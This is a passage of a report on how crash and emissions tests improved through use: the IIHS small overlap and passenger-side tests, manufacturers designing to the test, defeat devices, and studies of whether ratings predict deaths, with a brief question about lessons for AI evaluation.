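# Vehicle Crash Tests and Emissions Tests: How Official Measurement Improved Through Use, and What AI Evaluation Can Learn from It

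## How cars are tested for crashes and pollution

Standardised vehicle tests measure how well a car protects people in a crash and how much pollution it emits. In a crash test, engineers run a car into a barrier and use instrumented dummies to estimate what injuries the occupants would have suffered. In an emissions test, a driver follows a set pattern of speeds with the car on laboratory rollers while instruments measure the exhaust. Governments use some of the results to decide which cars may go on sale. Insurers, motoring organisations and governments publish others so that buyers can compare cars.

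Crash tests and emissions tests both began as narrow laboratory procedures. Manufacturers learned what the tests measured and designed cars to do well on them. They also took advantage of flexibility in the rules, and some, most famously Volkswagen, installed software to cheat on emissions tests. Regulators and private testers responded by adding tests, replacing old ones, or measuring emissions on the road.

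A test's *protocol* is its written procedure for set-up, measurements and scoring. Some protocols check whether a vehicle meets a *safety standard*, a legal minimum for sale. Others produce a *consumer rating*, a published score that helps buyers compare vehicles but that no law requires.

### The steps of a crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers, has run the same basic frontal test since 1995. According to IIHS's *Moderate overlap front*, a car travels at 40 mph (64 km/h) into a stationary barrier that only 40% of the car's width hits. Engineers call this share the *overlap*. The test simulates an off-centre, head-on crash between two vehicles, each travelling at a little under 40 mph. The overlap matters because the structure outside it absorbs much less of the impact. The US government's first rating test,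 from 1978, simulated a head-on collision with an identical vehicle at 100% overlap, according to *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, by IIHS researchers Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026).

Two belted dummies ride in the car. The driver dummy has the build of an average man, and the one behind it is the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old. IIHS added the rear dummy in 2022 so that the test would cover the back seat. Sensors in the head, neck, chest, legs and feet record forces, which engineers use to estimate the risk of injury to each part of the body. The rear dummy also has a pressure mat over its chest and a sensor that measures the tension in its belt.

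The engineers also measure *intrusion*, meaning how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit. This partly makes up for the limits of the dummies, because a dummy of one size in one posture may show little sign of injury in a half-collapsed cabin where a person sitting a little differently might be badly hurt. High-speed film and smears of greasepaint show how the dummies moved and what they struck.

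From these results, IIHS rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It warns that its frontal ratings compare only vehicles of similar weight, which buyers can easily miss. Hitting a fixed barrier is roughly like hitting a copy of the same car, so the severity of the crash depends on the car's own weight. A small hatchback and a large pickup can both earn "good", but if the two collide, the people in the hatchback will usually fare worse.

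IIHS has rated some cars without crashing them. Schumacher and her colleagues note that some ratings rest on a manufacturer's own test data, which IIHS verifies, and some carry over from another vehicle with the same structure. IIHS also publishes its protocols, so a manufacturer can rehearse the whole test in advance. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* lists them by version, with rating guidelines for the frontal test as recent as February 2026, and anyone can sign up for an email when a protocol changes substantially.

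Other crash tests follow the same logic but apply force to different parts of the car. In the side test that IIHS introduced in 2003, a moving barrier shaped like the front of a typical pickup or sport utility vehicle hits the car at 31 mph. The roof test of 2009 involved no collision. To earn a "good" rating, a roof had to withstand at least four times the vehicle's weight before it crushed by five inches. IIHS dropped that test in 2022 because virtually every vehicle was getting the top rating and federal rules by then required something similar. A rating that nearly every car achieves doesn't help people choose between cars, even if the ratings are accurate.

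### The steps of an emissions test

In a pollution test, the car's driven wheels sit on the rollers of a dynamometer, which works "like a treadmill for cars", according to *Testing at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A driver follows a *test cycle*, a fixed sequence of speeds, while a hose on the tailpipe collects the exhaust. Gas analysers measure the pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), the gases at issue in the later diesel scandals. Technicians weigh the fine particles in a clean room and use the carbon in the exhaust to calculate how much fuel the engine burned. As the US Code of Federal Regulations prescribes, they also sample the air that dilutes the exhaust, so that pollution already in the room is not attributed to the car. The result for each pollutant, usually a mass per mile or kilometre, must stay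 under a legal limit.

The American city test shows how precisely a driving cycle is specified. It begins with a cold engine in a room at 20 to 30°C, according to *US: Light-duty: FTP-75*, a page on the policy reference site TransportPolicy. The driver completes the city sequence, switches the engine off for ten minutes, then repeats the first 505 seconds with the engine hot. The repeat matters because engines and catalytic converters perform differently cold and warm. EPA's *Dynamometer Drive Schedules* provides the sequences as text files listing the car's speed at each second. This precision lets two laboratories compare their results, but it also lets an engine designer know exactly what the car will be doing at any moment of the test.

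A test cycle is useful only to the extent that it resembles real driving. The same EPA page compares the standard test with the LA-92, a sequence that California's regulator uses to improve its estimates of total vehicle emissions. The LA-92 has higher top and average speeds, harder acceleration, less idling and fewer stops per mile. California presumably needs it because the standard test doesn't resemble ordinary driving closely enough. EPA (1996) added supplementary tests because the standard procedure poorly represented aggressive driving, rapid changes of speed, driving just after start-up and the use of air conditioning.

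### Who runs the tests, and with what powers

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet crash safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards under a 1966 law that it also enforces, and its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) dates the first of them to February 1967. Under this system of *self-certification*, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle complies, having exercised "reasonable care", and NHTSA checks afterwards instead of approving cars itself. A compliance testing programme that dates from 1968 gives the agency some assurance, and a violation can cost up to $27,168. The written test procedures are for the government's checks. Manufacturers do not even have to design vehicles so that the procedures can be used on them, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a notice on enforcement.

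American emissions law works differently. Under the Clean Air Act, a manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from EPA before a vehicle can enter commerce. The certificate covers a group of similar vehicles and, according to EPA's *Mobile Sources Compliance Monitoring Program*, lasts for only one model year. Manufacturers still do most of the testing in their own facilities. EPA audits their data, repeats the tests on some of the vehicles and can test cars on the production line. It also tests vehicles already sold and in service, which is called *in-use testing*. According to EPA's *Overview of Certification and Compliance for Vehicles and Engines*, these vehicles generally belong to private owners, and EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing* gives their usual age as one to seven years. The law firm Daeryun Law notes that California's own regulator, the Air Resources Board,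 has separate emissions rules that other states may adopt. A manufacturer that satisfies EPA may therefore also have to meet California's rules.

Europe uses *type approval* for safety and emissions alike. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines it as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the requirements. Each member state has such an authority, and a type that fails cannot go on sale. The authority designates laboratories, which the regulation calls technical services, to carry out the tests. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for the vehicles it builds, stating that they match the approved type. (The American document of the same name comes from the government.)

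For years this system focused almost entirely on initial approval. The German carmakers' association, VDA, describes the old procedure as mainly a test of prototypes. An official Q&A, *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*, describes checks on cars already on the market as "virtually non-existent". The European Commission proposed a reform in January 2016, and it took effect on 1 September 2020. Member states must now test a minimum number of cars already on sale. National authorities and the Commission can now all order recalls. Previously, according to EUbusiness, the state that had approved the vehicle had to coordinate any recall.

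The Commission had also proposed removing the financial links between technical services and the manufacturers whose cars they test, because of the conflict of interest, but neither the Parliament nor the member states agreed. The reform did give the Commission a way around this problem in its own checks, which it pays for itself. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission may not use for these checks the technical service that did the original approval test.

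Consumer raters have no legal power. Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959. It became a research organisation a decade later and began publishing crash ratings in 1995. More than 100 insurers now support it, and IIHS's *Membership* reports that they account for 94% of US private car liability premiums. Because insurers pay for crashes, they have a financial interest in not overrating a weak car.

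Euro NCAP, the European counterpart, published its first results on 4 February 1997 with the backing of the International Automobile Federation, a consumer-testing organisation and the British and Swedish governments. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) reports that manufacturers previously had to pass only basic legal crash tests, whose results nobody published. *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*, from the British magazine What Car?, describes Euro NCAP as a not-for-profit body funded by its members and by governments. Manufacturers can decline to take part, and the only sanction is publicity, yet about 90% of models have a rating.

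### How a good score can mislead

Suppose a company adjusts its airbags and belts until a driver of the dummy's height and weight would survive the crash without serious injury, but does nothing for drivers 20 centimetres shorter. This is *designing to the test*, which means improving a product in the tested condition but not in similar untested ones. The company has broken no rule and average-sized drivers are safer, so the score misleads only people who assume it applies to drivers of every size.

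Crash-test raters want manufacturers to design cars with the tests in mind. IIHS's *Who we are* states that manufacturers "design cars and trucks with these tests in mind", and the institute counts this as an achievement. It becomes a problem when cars improve only under the tested conditions. The small overlap test later gave IIHS a way to check whether improvements extended beyond the conditions of its earlier tests.

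Suppose an emissions protocol allows any room temperature between 20 and 30°C. A second company discovers that its engine pollutes less from a warm start, so it always tests at 30°C. It has exploited a *test flexibility*, a choice the protocol permits that lowers the measured result without changing the product on the road. Because the car is unchanged, even drivers whose conditions match the test don't benefit.

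A third company writes software that recognises the first two minutes of the city cycle. The software runs the exhaust treatment at full strength when it detects that pattern and at half strength on any other journey. This makes it a *defeat device*, a design element that reduces emission control outside test conditions without a lawful justification. American rules require manufacturers to keep every emission control working throughout the test, and this car would comply with them. The offence is the reduced treatment on other journeys, which the laboratory test does not measure.

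These cases need different remedies. Testing with a dummy of another size would expose the first company, and a stricter rule on temperature would stop the second. Neither would work against the third. Catching it requires a measurement that the software cannot recognise as a test, and a regulator with the legal power to act on the results.

### What would count as a better test

A test can improve by covering more of what happens on the road. EPA's supplementary cycles of 1996 added fast driving and air conditioning to emissions testing, and the rear dummy extended crash testing to back-seat passengers.

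A test can also get better at predicting outcomes. *Outcome validity*, as this report uses the term, is the degree to which a score predicts the real result it stands for, such as deaths in crashes. (Measurement researchers call this predictive validity.) Checking it requires data from outside the laboratory. For crash ratings, this means comparing the death rates of people in well-rated and badly rated cars, preferably adjusting for who drives them and whether they wear seat belts. Covering more kinds of crashes does not guarantee better prediction, since a new test may reproduce a kind that hardly ever kills anyone.

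A test can also become harder to game. The Commission's rule about using a different laboratory helps with this, as does testing privately owned cars, which a manufacturer cannot specially prepare. But those cars still contain the manufacturer's software. If EPA runs one through the familiar cycle, the third company's program will detect the pattern just as it did when the car was new.

Raising a test's pass mark may push manufacturers to build better cars, and it can help ratings distinguish between cars again. But the test may still cover the same narrow range of driving and be just as easy to cheat.

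*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites car safety as one of the fields from which AI evaluators should learn to track real-world performance, refine their measurements and build institutions to carry out evaluations. Can tests of AI models improve as car tests did, by being used in governance while they are still flawed? What process of repeated revision and what independent testers would that require?

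## Small overlap crash tests and designing to the test

By 2012 nearly every new car did well in the frontal crash tests that IIHS and the US government ran, but frontal crashes still killed more than 10,000 people a year. IIHS president Adrian Lund made this point when he announced a harder test, in a release that Claims Journal reprinted. In the *small overlap* test, 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid five-foot-tall barrier at 40 mph. The test imitates a crash in which the front corner of a car strikes another vehicle, a tree or a utility pole.

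### Why a smaller overlap does more damage

Most cars have two long beams, the frame rails, running back from the front bumper. In a frontal crash they crumple and absorb energy that would otherwise reach the cabin. The rails are set in from the sides of the car, which leaves a strip on each side, about 20% of the car's width, with no structure to absorb energy, according to *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test* (Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues, 2013). A barrier that covers 40% of the front hits a rail, but one that covers 25% reaches only slightly past this strip and has a rounded inner edge, so the rail takes little of the load.

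The front wheel takes the impact instead, and the barrier drives it backwards into the hinge pillar (the post that carries the front door), the panel beneath the pedals and the sill under the door. These parts form the front corner of the cabin, and they collapse towards the driver's legs and feet.

The car also slides sideways, away from the barrier, while the driver keeps moving forwards and so gets closer to the door. The collapsing structure pushes the steering wheel and its airbag towards the middle of the car, by more than 10 cm in seven of the crashes that Sherwood's team at IIHS staged. The driver's head can then go through the gap between the airbag and the door, into the part of the cabin that is collapsing most. Side airbags could cover the gap, but manufacturers had designed them for side impacts. In the first cars that IIHS tested, many fired late, did not reach far enough forward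 or did not fire at all.

Crash dummies measured this danger poorly. In the development tests, no dummy's head hit anything hard and all the head readings were low, although the head is the second most frequently injured part of the body in real small overlap crashes. Sherwood and colleagues attributed this mismatch partly to the dummy, which doesn't move as far forward in a crash as a human body does.

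IIHS therefore gave the condition of the cabin a lot of weight. Under the *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2012), a car starts with a good rating and collects demerits. Up to 3 leave it good, 4 to 9 make it acceptable, 10 to 19 marginal, and 20 or more poor. A poor score for structure adds 10 demerits, so a car whose cabin collapses can't rate above marginal, even if the dummy's readings are perfect. A poor reading for the head or chest adds 20, so the car's overall rating is poor.

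### How IIHS found the gap and built the test

IIHS researchers found that small overlap crashes made up 24% of serious real-world frontal crashes involving cars with good ratings in the 40% test. A Swedish study, which Sherwood and colleagues also cite, found that they made up 34% of fatal frontal crashes. The 24% figure is partly a sign that the older test had worked, because when cars protect people well in one kind of crash, other kinds make up a larger share of the serious injuries that remain. At the time, no government standard or consumer rating in the US covered small overlap crashes, so manufacturers had little outside pressure to deal with them.

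Small overlap crashes were hard to represent in a test because they vary. A car may hit a tree, or it may hit another car head-on or at a slight angle. The team wanted to know whether a single barrier test could represent all of these. They ran 16 full-scale crashes with a Ford Fusion, a Mitsubishi Galant and a Volvo S60. Two of the six set-ups were collisions between cars, and the other four used barriers of different shapes and stiffness. The team tested the Ford and the Mitsubishi in all six set-ups and the Volvo in four.

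The Volvo performed best in every set-up in which it was tested. The researchers took this as confirmation that design features which help in one small overlap test also help in the others. They chose a flat, rigid barrier with a rounded corner because it moved the cars sideways about as much as a head-on collision with another car did. A narrower pole had not been severe enough to test the cabin properly.

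This was reasonable evidence for choosing a barrier, but it had a limit that mattered later. The three cars were designed before the IIHS test existed. Volvo had run similar tests of its own since the late 1980s, according to Claims Journal, so its car came from a long effort to deal with this type of crash. The study therefore could not show how a car tuned to this particular barrier would perform in other crashes. All 16 crashes also struck the driver's side.

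### The first results, and the redesigns

IIHS first tested 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars from the 2012 model year. The Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, and the Infiniti G was rated acceptable. Four cars were rated marginal, and four, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, were rated poor. The Lexus IS had up to ten times as much intrusion as the Volvo. The Volkswagen CC lost its driver's door, which had never happened in an IIHS test before. All 11 cars earned good scores for the dummy's head, neck and chest readings, so the differences in their overall ratings came from the other measurements.

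Manufacturers responded quickly. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, identified three approaches. Every redesign reinforced the cabin. Some also added energy-absorbing structures around the fenders, or parts that caught the barrier and pushed the car sideways off it. In eight models that the researchers tested before and after a redesign, intrusion into the cabin fell by 6 to 45 cm.

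In three of those cases, though, the risk of injury went up. A stiffer cabin deforms less but slows down more abruptly, and a car that glances off the barrier throws its driver further towards the door. Belts and airbags have to change to match, and in these three models the changes were not good enough. So a better structure didn't always make the driver safer, even at the exact speed, angle and seat that IIHS tested.

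Overall, the improvement was large. When the programme began, about 10% of the vehicles IIHS tested were rated good and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating after the changes.

### The passenger-side experiment of 2016

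IIHS engineers had noticed that some cars had extra front structure only on the driver's side. They saw this often enough to try moving the barrier to the passenger side, IIHS spokesman Russ Rader told Kelsey Mays in the Cars.com report *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. They started with two cars that had done well on the driver's side. The car with similar structure on both sides passed, but the one with visible upgrades only on the driver's side did worse on the passenger side.

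IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes a later, larger experiment. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led it, ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Her team also removed the bumper covers to see whether the structure underneath looked the same on both sides.

| Vehicle | Structure looked symmetrical? | Passenger-side rating (provisional) | Difference from the driver-side test |
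|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
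| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Only the Tucson kept its good rating. The RAV4 went from the best rating to the worst, and its door opened, so a passenger could have been thrown out.

Some of the differences may mean very little. IIHS crashed each vehicle once on the passenger side and thought the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests. Cars are also never perfectly symmetrical. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals, for instance, may brace the driver's footwell, and the passenger's footwell has no equivalent. But those mountings seem unlikely to account for a 13-inch difference. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, concluded that greater intrusion on the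 right was the main reason the ratings differed.

The Forester and CX-5 are in some ways the more worrying cases, because both looked symmetrical. Mueller's earlier research had found that manufacturers most often strengthened the cabin, which they could do with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness. Neither change is visible from outside, so looking under the bumper could not replace a crash test. IIHS thought Subaru and Mazda had probably strengthened the cabin this way on the driver's side only, though it did not report confirming it.

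As a control, IIHS also put two of the models, the symmetrical-looking CR-V and the visibly lopsided RAV4, through the older 40% test on the passenger side. Both performed about as well as they had on the driver's side and would have earned good ratings. Mueller's explanation was that manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the 40% test on what is the passenger side in America. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had no comparable reason to protect both sides against it.

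The RAV4 protected the passenger well in a type of crash that was already tested, but badly in an untested type at the same speed and on the same side. Fred Meier (2016), in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, suggested that this was another example of "working to the tests".

Still, the control group is only two cars, and it can't separate the effect of foreign tests from the effect of the extra time manufacturers had to prepare for the 40% crash. They had had two decades to build protection for that crash into their basic designs. The small overlap test was four years old, and many manufacturers had met it by altering models already on sale.

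### Gaming, or a sensible order of work?

Nobody broke a rule, and nobody disputes that drivers became safer. The dispute is over whether manufacturers had good reasons to fix the driver's side first or neglected passengers because IIHS wasn't testing the passenger side.

David Zuby, chief research officer at IIHS, said of manufacturers' driver-side improvements that "we encouraged them to do that in the short term" if it meant more vehicles got the improvements quickly. IIHS reasoned that every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. Rader similarly told Mays that if a full redesign was years away, a manufacturer could reinforce one side of the existing car sooner, and IIHS did not want to discourage that "Band-Aid approach". It expected manufacturers to protect both sides equally once they designed a model from scratch.

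Toyota gave the same account of the RAV4. It told Meier that "we took immediate steps to enhance performance on the driver's side" instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both sides. It said vehicles on its new platform, beginning with the 2016 Prius, had improvements on both. The Tucson also fits this account, since it was the newest design of the seven. Its predecessor had been poor in the driver-side test.

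This is a good argument for doing the driver's side first, but a weaker one for leaving the passenger's side alone afterwards. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. Some of the temporary fixes also lasted a long time. The 2014 Forester's marginal passenger-side rating still applied to the 2018 model, two years after IIHS had reported the problem.

A case from the year before is harder to defend on these grounds. When a vehicle comes in several body styles, IIHS usually tests the one that sells best. For the 2015 Ford F-150 pickup, that was the crew cab, which has four full doors, and it earned a good rating. After questions arose about the extended cab, which has smaller rear doors, IIHS tested it too and rated it only marginal (IIHS, 2015). The steering column moved back nearly eight inches, and the dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the instrument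 panel. Under the weights in the 2012 protocol, the extended cab's component scores add up to 15 demerits, 10 of them for its collapsed cabin.

Ford had added parts to the crew cab's frame and left them off the extended cab. The argument that every car has a driver doesn't justify the difference, since an extended cab has one too. Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had dealt with the crew cab first because that model made up 83% of retail sales of the 2015 F-150, and that it was adding countermeasures to the extended cab. IIHS's *2018 Ford F-150* records that from the next model year, 2016, the extended cab had the same "wheel blockers" as the crew cab, and a good rating.

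So Ford's order of work may also have been sensible, but buyers didn't know about it. Someone choosing an extended cab could easily have assumed that the F-150's good rating applied to it. They would not have learned otherwise from the government's ratings, because NHTSA had given every cab style five stars for frontal protection.

"Gaming" seems too strong for most of what happened in the first few years after 2012, when manufacturers were adapting old designs and IIHS was urging them to hurry. It fits better where the difference persisted in a design that the manufacturer could have changed. The motive also matters less than it might seem, because buyers had no way of knowing how far a good rating applied beyond the driver's seat in the version that IIHS had crashed.

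IIHS could have prevented the problem by choosing at random which side to test. It already did this in its roof-strength test, so manufacturers had to reinforce both sides of the roof. Rader told Mays that IIHS was considering the same approach for small overlap crashes. Had IIHS done this from the start, driver protection would have improved more slowly, because a quick fix on one side would not have guaranteed a better rating.

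### The passenger-side test

IIHS eventually gave the passenger side its own test and rating. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) describes a crash almost identical to the driver-side one, with the barrier on the right and a second dummy in the front passenger seat. A car needed a good or acceptable result in the passenger-side test to win the institute's highest award for 2018, Top Safety Pick+.

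Of the first 13 midsize cars, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None had a marginal or poor structure. The most common weakness was now the airbags, which protected inconsistently in five of the cars. In the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat, the passenger dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard.

Mueller thought some manufacturers had been "paying attention" in 2016, when IIHS had said it might add such a test. That's plausible, but the 2016 vehicles were small SUVs and these were newer midsize cars, so the two sets of results aren't a clean before-and-after comparison. Mueller also noted that many of the midsize cars had passenger airbags apparently designed for two tests, hers and an angled crash that the US government was considering for its own ratings.

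A vehicle could also earn a good rating despite differences between its two sides. The Mazda 6 had nine inches of intrusion at the lower hinge pillar on the passenger side, compared with five on the driver's side, but still rated good overall because its belts and airbags worked well.

IIHS didn't have time to crash every model before the 2018 awards, so for cars with a good driver-side rating it also accepted manufacturers' own test data, with occasional audits. This extended the new requirement to more cars sooner, but IIHS had to rely on manufacturers to run many of the crashes. IIHS reported that by 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested was rated good on both sides, and that drivers in good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than those in poor-rated ones.

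### The same pattern in the back seat

The 40% test also had a gap, because its only dummy sat in the driver's seat from 1995 until 2022. During that time, manufacturers strengthened cabins and gave the front seats better airbags and belts. Front belts now have tensioners, which tighten the belt the moment a crash begins, and force limiters, which then let out a little webbing so the belt doesn't break the wearer's ribs. In 2022, fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts in the back.

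The rear used to be much safer than the front in this kind of crash, because survival depended mostly on how far the front of the cabin crumpled. Once cabins stopped crumpling, the quality of the belts and airbags mattered more, and the front became the safer place. In vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, a belted person in the back is 46% more likely to suffer a fatal injury than one in the front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). This is because protection improved more in the front than in the back. The back seat did not become more dangerous, as IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* points out.

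All 15 small SUVs in the first group IIHS tested with the new rear dummy had good ratings in the original version of the test. In the new version, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. The Hyundai Tucson, the one success of the 2016 experiment, was among those rated poor. Hyundai had protected both front seats well, but buyers could not tell from that how well the car protected people in the rear.

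This resembles the small overlap case, but there is less sign that manufacturers decided to favour the test. In the small overlap case, Toyota and Ford had added parts where IIHS tested and left them out of a matching place where it didn't. In the back seat, manufacturers had little outside reason to fit technology they already had, and for years most of them didn't.

The new test also needed correcting. In 2024 the institute changed the scoring to better account for where the shoulder belt lies on the rear dummy's chest, using a new measure that combines belt position and chest compression (IIHS, 2024). The RAV4's rating dropped from acceptable to marginal, although the car had not changed.

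IIHS then pressed automakers by tightening its award requirements, as it had with the passenger side. In 2025 a vehicle needed a good rating in the updated test for the higher award and an acceptable one for the basic award. For 2026, four years after the test began, IIHS (2026) required a good rating for both. By March, 63 vehicles had qualified, including new versions of three small SUVs that had fallen short in 2022, the Tucson, the Honda HR-V and the Subaru Forester. No minivan had qualified, which IIHS president David Harkey called disappointing, "considering that these are supposed to be family vehicles".

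## Whether better crash-test ratings mean fewer deaths

Crash ratings are meant to show buyers which cars they are less likely to die in. Whether they do is a question of outcome validity, which is hard to answer because different people drive different cars. If cautious parents drive the good-rated cars and teenagers drive the poor-rated ones, fewer people will die in the good-rated cars even if both protect people equally well.

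These differences can be large. In a study requested by Congress, NHTSA (1994) modeled head-on collisions between a 3,000-pound car driven by a 20-year-old man and a 2,500-pound car driven by a 50-year-old woman, both wearing seat belts. Its formulas predicted 10.8 times as many deaths among the women as among the men. Researchers who ignore age, sex and car weight can easily mistake the effects of these factors for the effect of a rating.

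Researchers also have to decide what to divide the deaths by. Deaths per registered vehicle are easy to calculate, but a car can have a low rate because it protects people well or because it seldom crashes. Deaths per crash avoid that problem. Researchers can also compare how two drivers fared in the same collision.

### What IIHS's researchers found

*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) checked the 40% overlap test against two-vehicle collisions. In head-on crashes, the driver of a good-rated vehicle had 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of a poor-rated one. The confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 28% to 91%, so the benefit could have been modest or very large.

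When Farmer included two-vehicle crashes of all types, the figure fell to 34% and was no longer statistically significant. The confidence interval seems to have run from −22% to 65%, although Schumacher and colleagues print it as −0.22% to 0.65%, evidently by mistake. The data therefore could not rule out a somewhat higher risk in the good-rated vehicle. A smaller figure is expected when all crash types are included, because better frontal protection helps less when a car is hit from the side. The broader figure still matters to buyers, because they can't know which type of crash they will have.

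The evidence for the side test is stronger. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, studied only vehicles with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so the presence or absence of these airbags could not explain the results. They counted drivers who died in left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009 and divided by the estimated number of drivers in such crashes. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, they found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. Compared with the same poor-rated group, drivers were 64% less likely to die in acceptable vehicles and 49% less likely in marginal ones.

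Teoh and Lund gave no confidence intervals, but all three results were significant at the 0.01 level. They chose this threshold, which is stricter than the usual 0.05, because their crash counts came from a sample. The raw reduction for good-rated vehicles was 76%, so adjustment made little difference.

They also checked which parts of the rating predicted deaths. When they put every component in the same model, only the score for the vehicle's structure was still significantly related to the risk of dying. This supports IIHS's practice of measuring damage to the cabin as well as the forces on the dummy.

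Teoh and Lund also found that, per registered vehicle, people in good-rated vehicles died 68% less often than people in poor-rated ones when something hit their own side of the car, 57% less often in frontal crashes, and 65% less often in rear crashes. They thought that a stronger cabin helps in many types of crash, which is plausible, but it's less obvious why a side structure would help almost as much when the car is hit from behind. The rear-crash figure is noisy because it's based on few deaths, but the pattern is also what one would see if safer drivers owned the good-rated vehicles. The 70% figure is less exposed to this problem because it counts deaths per crash. It could still be too high if drivers of poor-rated vehicles had more violent crashes, as Teoh and Lund acknowledged.

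The 12% reduction that IIHS reported in 2023 for vehicles rated good in the small overlap test looks weak by comparison. The study, by Teoh and Monfort, also adjusted for driver and vehicle differences. It found reductions of 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, so good vehicles did almost no better than acceptable ones.

However, the 12% applies to all frontal crashes, most of which are not small overlap crashes. Suppose that small overlap crashes cause a quarter of frontal deaths, roughly their share of serious frontal crashes in IIHS's earlier research. If the redesigned cars were safer only in those crashes, the risk of dying in one would have to fall by about half to reduce all frontal deaths by 12%. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect on small overlap crashes, because stiffer cabins should help in other crashes too.

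### Studies from outside IIHS

In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, the economists Harless and Hoffer (2007) dealt with differences between drivers by comparing ratings within a vehicle line, meaning a model that had gone through the same test more than once over the years. Buyers of one version of a model are probably much like buyers of the next, so a change in the death rate is more likely to come from the vehicle.

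The government's frontal ratings predicted deaths in cars well, with large and significant differences between five-star cars and those with fewer stars. The smaller sample of IIHS ratings also predicted deaths in cars. Neither set of ratings predicted deaths in trucks. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007), trucks with the worst possible rating had lower average driver death rates than trucks with the best. Harless and Hoffer urged caution about the IIHS result for trucks because they had so few trucks to compare.

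They also reviewed earlier research on the government's test and found a pattern like Farmer's. Studies of crashes that closely resembled the laboratory test usually found that ratings predicted the risk, while studies of other crashes found limited or no evidence that they did.

*U.S. Consumer Crash Test Results and Injury Risk in Police-Reported Crashes* reports a weaker link. Neither the full-width test nor the offset test alone correlated significantly with injury risk. Combining the two gave a stronger relationship, but the researchers still called the correlations weak. They blamed the police reports, which describe injuries in much less detail than a crash laboratory does. That may be right, but the correlations would also be weak if the tests were poor predictors.

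In Europe, *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) compared cars that had collided with each other. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, counting only severe and fatal injuries. There was no significant difference in minor injuries. *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005) found that the risk of a severe or fatal injury fell by 12% with each star, and the risk of death or long-term disability by 7%. It found no link between the number of stars and the risk of being injured at all.

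These studies are not completely independent of Euro NCAP. Lie worked for the Swedish National Road Administration, and the Swedish government helped launch the programme.

An analysis of British crashes from 1996 to 2008 found no significant relationship between Euro NCAP scores and death or severe injury. This counts against the ratings, because the researchers had selected 1,259 cases that resembled the test. But their estimates were very imprecise. The odds of severe head injury for drivers of cars in one of the worse categories could have been anywhere from a fifth to 1.7 times the odds for drivers of cars in the best category. With intervals that wide, the study could easily have missed a 30% reduction.

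For cars, a better rating probably means a lower risk of death, at least in crashes similar to the test. The evidence for trucks is much thinner.

### How IIHS arrived at 48,352 lives

In June 2026, Schumacher and colleagues estimated that vehicle improvements made in response to IIHS's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, or about 1,860 a year. For comparison, 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*.

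The calculation starts with the *effectiveness* of a good rating, which is the percentage by which the death rate per registered vehicle is lower in good-rated vehicles than in all other rated vehicles. If the rate is 80 deaths per million in good-rated vehicles and 100 per million in the rest, effectiveness is 20%.

The researchers then asked how many people would have died in a given year if the share of good-rated vehicles on the road had never risen. With the terms rearranged slightly, their formula is:

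Lives saved = D × E × (G₁ − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G₁)

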